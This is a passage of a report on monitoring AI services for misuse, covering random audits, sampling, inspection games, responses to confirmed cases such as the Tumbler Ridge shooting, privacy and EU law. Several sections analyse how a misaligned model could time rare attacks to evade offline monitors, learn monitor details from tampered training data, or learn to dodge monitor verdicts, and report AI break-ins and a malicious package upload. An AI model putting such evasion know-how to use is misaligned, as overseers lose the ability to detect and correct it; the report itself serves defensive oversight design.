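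A stronger monitor can do most of the searching in the range below C. Suppose it rereads a random 5% of those conversations, or about 49,500 a day, which contain one harmful conversation on average. If it flags 90% of harmful conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones, people have about 50 flagged conversations to read each day, which takes two and a half hours. In 20 days they find about 18 harmful conversations. Each counts as 20 because the sample is 5%, so the estimate is 18 a day. This is below the true figure of 20 because the stronger monitor also misses some harm, and it would be much lower if both monitors missed the same kinds of harm. To test for that, people have to read conversations that neither monitor flagged.

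### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses both random and score-based audits. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes its National Research Program, which audits a random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year. The program samples some groups of taxpayers more heavily than others and uses weights to correct for this. Auditors check these returns almost line by line. Separate operational audits mostly cover returns with high risk scores and examine specific issues.

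The IRS uses only the random audits to estimate unreported income tax and to train that risk score, so the score doesn't learn from its own selections. But random audits burden honest taxpayers, and the sample has been shrinking.

Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could both recover money and measure what was missed. They replayed research audits from 2006 to 2014. Each year a program chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, learned the results a year later and estimated the average underpayment. In this table, bias is how far the estimates were from the truth on average, and spread is how much they varied between runs:

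| How the program chose returns | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted underpayment first | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest first, some random; estimate from a model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same audits; estimate from the random ones only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
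| Lottery weighted by risk | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Weighted lottery tuned for steadier estimates | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Auditing the cases with the highest predictions recovered the most money but gave an estimate that was consistently wrong. The error would have been hard to notice because every run gave a similar estimate. Making about a tenth of the audits random cut the bias by more than half.

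Henderson and colleagues developed the weighted lottery. Software sorts returns into bands by predicted underpayment, picks a band at random with odds that favour high-risk bands, and then picks a random return from that band. One setting controls how strongly the odds favour high-risk bands, and another sets a minimum chance for each band. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the Horvitz–Thompson formula applies. The lottery recovered about as much money as the other targeted methods, with differences within the margin of error.

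An AI company checking conversations for misuse would learn much less from each random check than the IRS learns from each random audit. Nearly half of the randomly chosen returns in the study had an underpayment of at least $200, whereas one conversation in 10,000 is harmful in the worked example. Unlike an audit, a random check of a conversation takes none of the user's time, but it exposes private text from someone who has almost certainly done nothing wrong. That is another reason to keep the sample small and concentrate it where harm is more likely.

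AI companies could also make their random checks as thorough as the IRS's random audits. A random check is supposed to establish the truth, so it should take longer than an ordinary review. A quick read would miss the same well-hidden harm that reviewers miss in the main queue, and the estimate of missed harm would be too low.

### How accountants and lawyers sample

Accountants use *monetary-unit sampling* to concentrate on large amounts without ignoring small ones. An auditor with $10 million of invoices might select every 100,000th dollar from a random starting point and check the invoice that contains it. The auditor then has a 50% chance of checking a $50,000 invoice and a 1% chance of checking a $1,000 invoice, and is certain to check any invoice of $100,000 or more. If the auditor finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the total overstatement is below about $300,000.

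A review team can sample cases in proportion to their expected harm, much as accountants sample invoices in proportion to their recorded value. An invoice that should be $100,000 but is recorded as $10 is then almost never selected, and neither is a catastrophic request that the monitor scores near zero. Giving every case a minimum chance of selection reduces this problem.

Lawyers who use software to rank documents for a lawsuit can estimate how many relevant ones they missed with an *elusion test*. After reading the top of the ranking, they draw a random sample from the documents they plan to leave unread. The share of relevant documents in that sample is the elusion rate. Suppose they have found 8,000 relevant documents and 200,000 remain unread. If a sample of 2,000 contains 20 relevant ones, the elusion rate is 1%. That implies about 2,000 missed relevant documents and a recall of about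 80%.

The elusion rate can be very low even when recall is poor. In the worked example, only 0.004% of the conversations below cut-off B are harmful, yet these contain 40% of the harm. Monitoring teams should therefore convert the elusion rate to recall and report that with a confidence interval.

### Errors that software can't flag

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated a review system for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. Some errors in the simulation leave no trace for software to find. A 2025 law will make states pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment errors reach 6% of the total, so states want staff to check more applications before paying benefits.

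The simulation compared two ways of choosing what to check. A risk score ranks applications by how likely they are to contain an error, but staff still have to find it. An AI flag points to a specific discrepancy, such as wages that don't match a payslip. In a combined system, staff checked all the flags first, then reviewed unflagged applications in order of risk.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6% limit, AI flags alone brought 19 below it, risk-ranked review alone brought 25, and the combined system brought 26. Where risk-ranked review and the combined system could both reach the limit, risk-ranked review typically cost about seven times as much. The documents in a case file don't show a job that the applicant never mentioned, and in Massachusetts staff ran out of useful flags while the state was still above the limit.

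The sevenfold saving depends on assumptions about how well an AI system would work, because no AI system flagged real applications. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag would take 5 minutes and correct a real error 80% of the time, while an ordinary check of one part of a file would take 10 minutes and succeed 50% of the time. The combined system kept its advantage in most jurisdictions when these and other assumptions varied. The result for AI flags alone was much less stable, with flags bringing anywhere from 14 to all 27 jurisdictions below the limit, depending on which errors the software could detect.

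This supports reviewing some cases that the software hasn't flagged, but the simulated staff chose those cases by risk, not at random. The random checks came earlier, during data collection. Every month, states draw a random sample of households, interview them again and gather new evidence. Without those audits, no one would know that undisclosed income is a problem, and there would be no examples from them to train the risk score. An AI company that skipped random checks would have no comparable way to discover which harms its monitor can't detect.

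### When people adapt to the monitor

The calculations so far assume that misses are accidental. But some people will deliberately try to stay below the cut-off, and reviewers won't catch those who succeed if they never read cases below it.

Game theorists study this with *inspection games*. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains why no fixed choice is stable. People who gain from breaking the rules will break them if inspectors never check. If inspectors always check, people comply, and the inspectors would then rather save the effort. In equilibrium, inspectors check at random and some people still break the rules.

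Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, applied the idea to employees who snoop on medical records. Vanderbilt University Medical Center had about 1.8 million record accesses on a typical workday, which raised more than 30,000 alerts. The researchers modelled a smaller set of alerts, such as those raised when an employee opens the record of a neighbour or of someone with the same surname. In their model, employees know the audit policy and choose whose record to open, or choose not to snoop.

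Auditing alert types in order of seriousness did very badly, because employees could predict which alerts auditors wouldn't reach. Yan and colleagues' policy instead drew the order at random, with carefully chosen odds, and limited the time spent on each type. With a budget of 90 audits, less than a quarter of the average number of alerts, it deterred every potential snooper in the model. The researchers chose the gains and penalties themselves, so the result supports random ordering but doesn't show how many audits a real hospital needs.

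Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, assumed the attacker had even more information, including which alerts reviewers had already investigated. Their software repeatedly calculated the attacker's best response to the current review policy and the defender's best response to the current attacks, then recalculated the best mix of policies. In tests on fraud and network intrusion, the resulting randomised policies did better than the alternatives in nearly all cases, even when some assumptions about the attacker were wrong.

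How often reviewers need to check depends on what a violator can lose. Suppose someone gains *G* from an attempt that nobody checks and loses *L* if a reviewer catches it. The attempt stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught is above *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss is nine times the gain, any chance above 10% is enough. This model fits a hospital employee who could lose a career much better than a user who can open another free account in a minute. For that user, *L* is close to zero, so no practical rate of checks will be a deterrent, and random checks mainly help the operator learn what the monitor is missing.

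### Many attempts or one

Random checks have an advantage over a monitor against someone who tries repeatedly. A monitor that misses one attempt will probably miss similar ones for the same reason, but random selection gives each attempt a new chance of review. If that chance is 5%, the probability that reviewers read at least one of 14 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Reaching 95% takes 59 attempts. On average, 19 attempts go unread before the first review, so random checks at this rate protect only against harm that is small or reversible each time. If reviewers recognise 80% of the attempts they read, the chance of detection per attempt falls to 4%, and it takes 17 attempts to reach a 50% chance of detecting at least one.

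A single irreversible act faces only the 5%, and a review that comes after the act can't undo it.

Randomly checking even 5% of ordinary traffic is impractical. In the worked example, it would mean reading 49,500 cases a day below cut-off C. If the operator spread 106 random reads over everything below cut-off B, each attempt would have about a 0.01% chance of review, and it would take about 6,500 attempts to reach a 50% chance that at least one was reviewed. High rates are practical only for small groups of cases that could do unusual damage. For example, if a company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day with access to its training systems, a 5% random check means reading 50 of them.

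Anthropic's case for its offline monitoring also depends on the assumption that a misbehaving model would probably act more than once. According to the company's April report, even if the model attacks at each opportunity with the probability that maximizes the chance of exactly one attack, there is a 63% chance that it never attacks or attacks at least twice.

That 63% consists of a 37% chance of no attack and a 26% chance of two or more. Monitoring matters only if there is an attack, and the chance of at least one attack is also 63%. Given a first attack, the chance of a second is therefore 26 ÷ 63, or about 42%. Anthropic adds that "never or at least twice" becomes more likely if the model attacks with any probability other than that one. This is true, but for a model that attacks more rarely, the increase comes from a higher chance that it never attacks.

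The table extends the calculation to other averages. Its last two columns show the chance of catching at least one attack, given that there is one. They compare a 5% chance per attack with the 32% recall of the invented pipeline described earlier, and assume that misses are unrelated:

| Average number of attacks | Chance of any attack | Chance of a second, given a first | Caught at 5% per attack | Caught at 32% per attack |
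|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 5% | 5% | 33% |
| 1 | 63% | 42% | 8% | 43% |
| 3 | 95% | 84% | 15% | 65% |
| 10 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 39% | 96% |

Anthropic's argument is strong when a widely used model has a general tendency to misbehave. If the company's agents produce 50 million transcripts a week and the model misbehaves in one per million, it makes 50 attempts a week. The argument is much weaker for a model that misbehaves only when it has a rare and valuable opportunity, because it may get just one or two such opportunities.

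Anthropic recognises some of these limits. Its April report makes an exception for a first attack that changes the model's weights or prompts to discourage later ones, and calls offline monitoring unsuitable for irreversible actions. Its August report argues separately about reversible and irreversible threats. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong commentary, the argument for reversible threats is that the model makes several attempts, many of them happen where monitors are running, the monitors detect at least one, and the company then limits the harm.

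The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show how that chain can fail. The behaviour did repeat, but the live monitoring didn't cover most of this testing. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar pointed out that one incident from April went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argued that nothing in the company's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That may be too harsh, since Anthropic's monitors flagged much of the behaviour when the company later ran them on the transcripts.

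A random check of all traffic, monitored or not, is very unlikely to find incidents this rare, but it could reveal that a whole category of transcripts has no monitor scores.

### What a block and a silent review reveal

When a monitor visibly blocks requests, users learn immediately whether each one is allowed. An honest user can use that information to rephrase a question or appeal, but a dishonest one can keep trying different requests to find out what the monitor allows.

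When a conversation is reviewed offline, the user doesn't find out at the time whether a person read it, how the monitor scored it or whether the reviewer was suspicious. If the operator later acts on the whole account, the user still can't easily tell which conversation led to the decision. In April, Anthropic cited this lack of feedback as one reason to think Claude Mythos Preview couldn't work out how to exploit weaknesses in Anthropic's offline monitors. It also acknowledged that these protections rely significantly on secrecy. They would be weaker against a model that had learned the details, for example from tampered training data.

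If a monitor's verdict affects a model's reward during training, the model may learn to avoid the verdict without giving up the behaviour. When Anthropic built a monitor for its training environments in 2026, it changed the design to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the monitor. Operators should likewise keep some random checks separate from anything that rewards or corrects the model, so that the results remain a fair measure of what the monitor misses.

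Keeping checks secret weakens deterrence, because checks can't deter people who don't know about them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses what happens when an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover. Suppose the inspector has one inspection for five periods, and a violator would lose as much by being caught as they would gain by succeeding. The inspector should inspect in the first period with a probability of one in six. If the inspection is still unused, the probability rises to one in five in the second period, one in four in the third and one in three in the fourth, and the inspector is certain to use it in the last.

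In this game the violator sees every inspection and can break the rules freely once the inspector has used the only one. Users of an AI service can't see reviews, so the operator should avoid revealing when the day's review budget has run out. The inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, which suits an operator who can't count them.

Von Stengel also finds that the inspector does better by committing to the random schedule in advance. The other side then obeys the rules as long as the inspector has inspections left. An AI company can likewise announce how many randomly chosen low-scoring cases its reviewers read, without saying which ones. Yan and colleagues' snoopers also knew the odds but not the outcome of the draw. The selection has to be truly random, because if software picks every hundredth case, someone who learns the pattern can avoid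 the check.

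## Acting on a confirmed case

After a reviewer confirms that a case is harmful, someone still has to decide what to do, which adds another factor to the pipeline formula. In the earlier illustration, reviewers recognised 324 of 1,000 harmful transcripts. If the company acts effectively on half of those, it deals with 162. If its rules for acting are unclear or slow, that number can fall to zero even when every earlier stage works.

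### The possible responses

| Response | What it can prevent | Loss if the reviewer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the user | More misuse by someone careless or impulsive | Annoyance |
| Restrict tools or switch to a weaker model | Harm that needs the stronger abilities | Slower or worse work |
| Suspend the account | More harm through that account | Lost work, perhaps a lost customer |
| Reverse the action | Lasting damage, such as deleted records | Legitimate work undone |
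| Investigate related accounts | The same person carrying on under another name | Reviewers read more people's private text |
| Tell the authorities | Harm outside the service | Police question an innocent person |

Operators often combine several responses to a confirmed case. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026) describes a graded approach to people who ask ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material, with warnings, temporary suspensions, and permanent removal for repeated violations.

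The right response also depends on who caused the harm. If criminals have stolen a company's login details, suspending the company punishes the victim, so the operator should cancel the stolen credentials and tell the company. If an agent misbehaved on its own, suspending its user does nothing about the model, so the operator has to stop the session, repair the damage and look for the same behaviour elsewhere. Some damage spreads too far to reverse. Deleting the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI, for example, would not have cleaned the systems that had already installed it.

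### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

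TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI employees debated whether to contact the police about chats that described gun violence. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, from a law firm on the plaintiffs' side, relays the Journal's report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account, some wanted to alert the police, and company leaders decided against it. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports the province's allegation, so far untested in court, that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was among the leaders who overruled the safety team.

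The monitor flagged the right account, people read it, and they had about eight months to act, so better ranking or faster reading would not have helped. The ban closed one account, but the shooter also used a second one, which OpenAI's system for catching repeat violators missed. OpenAI found it only after her name became public. Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack, because the police would also have needed grounds to act on descriptions of violence that named no date or target.

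OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer the case, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account if it discovered the account today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the automated thresholds.

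O'Leary said the work with experts on the criteria took place several months before her letter of 26 February. If the looser criteria were already in force before the shooting, reviewing accounts banned for violence again might have led OpenAI to refer the shooter's account. An operator that changes its rule for when to act should therefore apply the new rule to closed cases too, starting with the most serious.

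### How low to set the standard for telling the police

One argument for a lower standard is that people who plan violence may never tell a chatbot when or where. A reviewer who waits for those details will miss the people who never give them. The police can check things the reviewer can't, such as whether the person owns guns or has threatened anyone before. A banned user can also switch to another AI model, and according to OpenAI, the shooter wrote that she would.

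The main argument against a lower standard for reporting users to the police is that more innocent people would be reported. Novelists and people with intrusive thoughts also write about violence. A police visit can be frightening or dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis, and people who expect one may stop asking for help. A provider with users around the world would also report some of them to police forces that abuse their powers.

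In an invented example, reviewers confirm 10,000 violent accounts a year, and five of the users will go on to attack someone. Under a strict standard, reviewers refer 100 accounts to the police, including one of the five. Under a looser standard, they refer 2,000, including four. The looser standard adds 1,900 reports, three of which concern a future attacker. If the police can stop one in five of the attacks they hear about, this prevents 0.6 more attacks a year, or one for about every 3,200 mistaken reports. That could be worthwhile if a mistaken report leads to a conversation with a mental health worker, but much less so if it leads to an armed search.

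Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or over two a day. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. Without earlier counts and police outcomes, outsiders can't tell how far the standard for referral has fallen or how many referrals were mistaken. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, planned for early 2027, could fill some of those gaps.

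Child abuse material is much easier to judge than a violent conversation. Reviewers can usually see whether an image is abusive, but to assess a violent conversation they have to predict what someone will do. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day.

A company can respond to a violent conversation without involving the police. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. In October it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone is fixating on violence, and that it could temporarily pause an account after repeated endings. These steps need less evidence than a police referral because a mistake does less harm.

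Whatever the standard, staff need to know who decides, how quickly, and what happens when reviewers disagree. One workable rule is that two trained reviewers can refer a case unless, within 24 hours, a named senior person records a reason not to. The operator can test its rule by giving the same past cases to two separate panels. If the panels often reach different decisions, the rule is too vague.

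Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, writes that Anthropic reported two conversations to the police within six weeks without having published a threshold for doing so. OpenAI does publish its general test. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), reviewers escalate potentially serious cases for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when a case poses an imminent and credible risk to others.

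### What human reading costs in privacy

In the worked example, reviewers who read down to cut-off B open 1,000 harmless conversations a day, compared with ten if they stop at cut-off A. For each additional harmful conversation they find between A and B, they open 33 harmless ones, and the users in those conversations lose some privacy. The operator can include this loss in *R*, the cost of a review, alongside the reviewer's wage.

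Limits on access reduce the loss of privacy from human review. OpenAI says its reviewers work in secure systems with limited access to user information. Anthropic has stricter rules for business customers of its most capable models. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic has kept these customers' prompts and outputs for 30 days since June 2026. No employee can read them by default, but a small set of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled route, for example when software flags the content. A log that the reviewers can't alter records every access. After 30 days, the software deletes everything except flagged material and data that the law requires Anthropic to keep.

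Deleting records protects customers but limits later searches. Anthropic didn't find January's break-in until August, and the fault on its contractor platforms lasted about eleven months. If a 30-day retention limit had applied to those records, most of the unflagged ones would have been deleted before anyone looked.

### Monitoring customers who keep their own data

Many banks, hospitals and law firms insist on *zero data retention*, under which the provider checks each request and then discards it. This works against a request that is harmful by itself, but not against a task that an attacker has split into many harmless-looking requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

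Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in November 2026. The customer stores its conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated monitors scan a rolling window of these conversations for patterns such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or signs of stolen credentials. When they find one, the software creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses, for the customer's security team to investigate. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the monitoring.

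Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says many customers want their own employees to check the alerts. A bank's security team can find out in minutes whether a colleague had permission to test a system, which an outside reviewer might never learn. But the customer then has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A small firm might see one real case a year, and people are bad at recognising what they rarely see.

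Sending alerts to the customer is weakest when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because a company set up to commit fraud would receive the alerts about its own fraud. Anthropic's announcement gives no deadline for customers to act and no procedure for alerts they ignore. Automatic checks of single requests still run, but they miss patterns across requests.

Anthropic also loses the reviewers' verdicts, which it would need to measure precision. Customers could send Anthropic counts of correct and false alerts without sharing any text, and could plant test cases in their own traffic.

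OpenAI is testing a similar system. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the prompts or responses behind it. The signal gives the provider a chance to act against a dishonest customer, though on very little information.

### European rules on automated decisions and human oversight

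Three EU laws affect the choice between blocking and review:

| Rule | Where it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person | A contractual need, a specific law or explicit consent, plus safeguards for the person |
| Article 20 of the Digital Services Act | Complaints to online platforms about removals, suspensions and similar decisions; small firms are mostly exempt | Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and software can't decide it alone |
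| Article 14 of the AI Act | AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system |

None of these rules requires a person to approve every block. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, refusing one message would rarely count as a significant effect, but suspending an account that someone needs for work might. If the provider relies on a contract or consent, the user must be able to get a person to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. An automatic suspension therefore needs an appeal to someone who can reverse it.

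A decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if a human reviewer merely approves the score. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber deactivated drivers its software suspected of fraud. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A ranked queue satisfies the rule only if reviewers read the case and can disagree with the monitor's score.

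The Digital Services Act lets a platform remove content automatically and requires human involvement only when the user complains. It defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, which clearly includes social networks but generally not private chatbot conversations.

The AI Act's high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and some police work. It doesn't include ordinary misuse monitoring, but it does include systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. An employer that used monitoring alerts to judge its staff could fall under Article 14, which also requires measures against automation bias. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for listed uses. Designers therefore need to check which date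 is in force.

### Whether an unread flag creates liability

A ranked queue leaves a record of cases that the monitor flagged as suspicious but nobody reviewed. After an attack, one of those flags may look like an ignored warning.

The clearest existing duties depend on what a provider knows. US federal law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they have actual knowledge of it, but doesn't require them to search for it. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unsettled how far Article 18 covers private chatbot conversations, and whether a software score that no human has reviewed counts as knowledge or awareness.

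The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits raise the question of whether an AI company must warn people whom a user might harm. Survivors and relatives accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. On 7 December 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company argued that it doesn't have the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times. Those refusals support its case that the model behaved well, but a monitor that ranks whole accounts could also use so many refusals as a warning sign.

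The judge hasn't ruled on the duty to warn. People had read the June account, so even a ruling against OpenAI might not settle whether the duty applies to flags that nobody read. A negligence claim could depend on whether the provider's review was reasonable, so the size of the review budget and the order of the queue could matter. In the worked example, a conversation between cut-offs A and B has a 3% chance of being harmful, so leaving it unread is easier to defend than ignoring one above A, where the chance is 75%.

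Operators who are tempted to keep fewer records risk a penalty in US federal court if they fail to preserve electronic evidence they should have kept for a lawsuit. Without the discarded flags, they also can't find out which stage failed. Records that are kept may become public. On 3 December, the judge refused to seal the shooter's conversations and allowed only narrow redactions, for weapons instructions and references to third parties. An operator's best protection is probably a log of each unread case's score, its place in the queue and the point where reviewers stopped that day, so that the operator can show they spent their time on more urgent cases.
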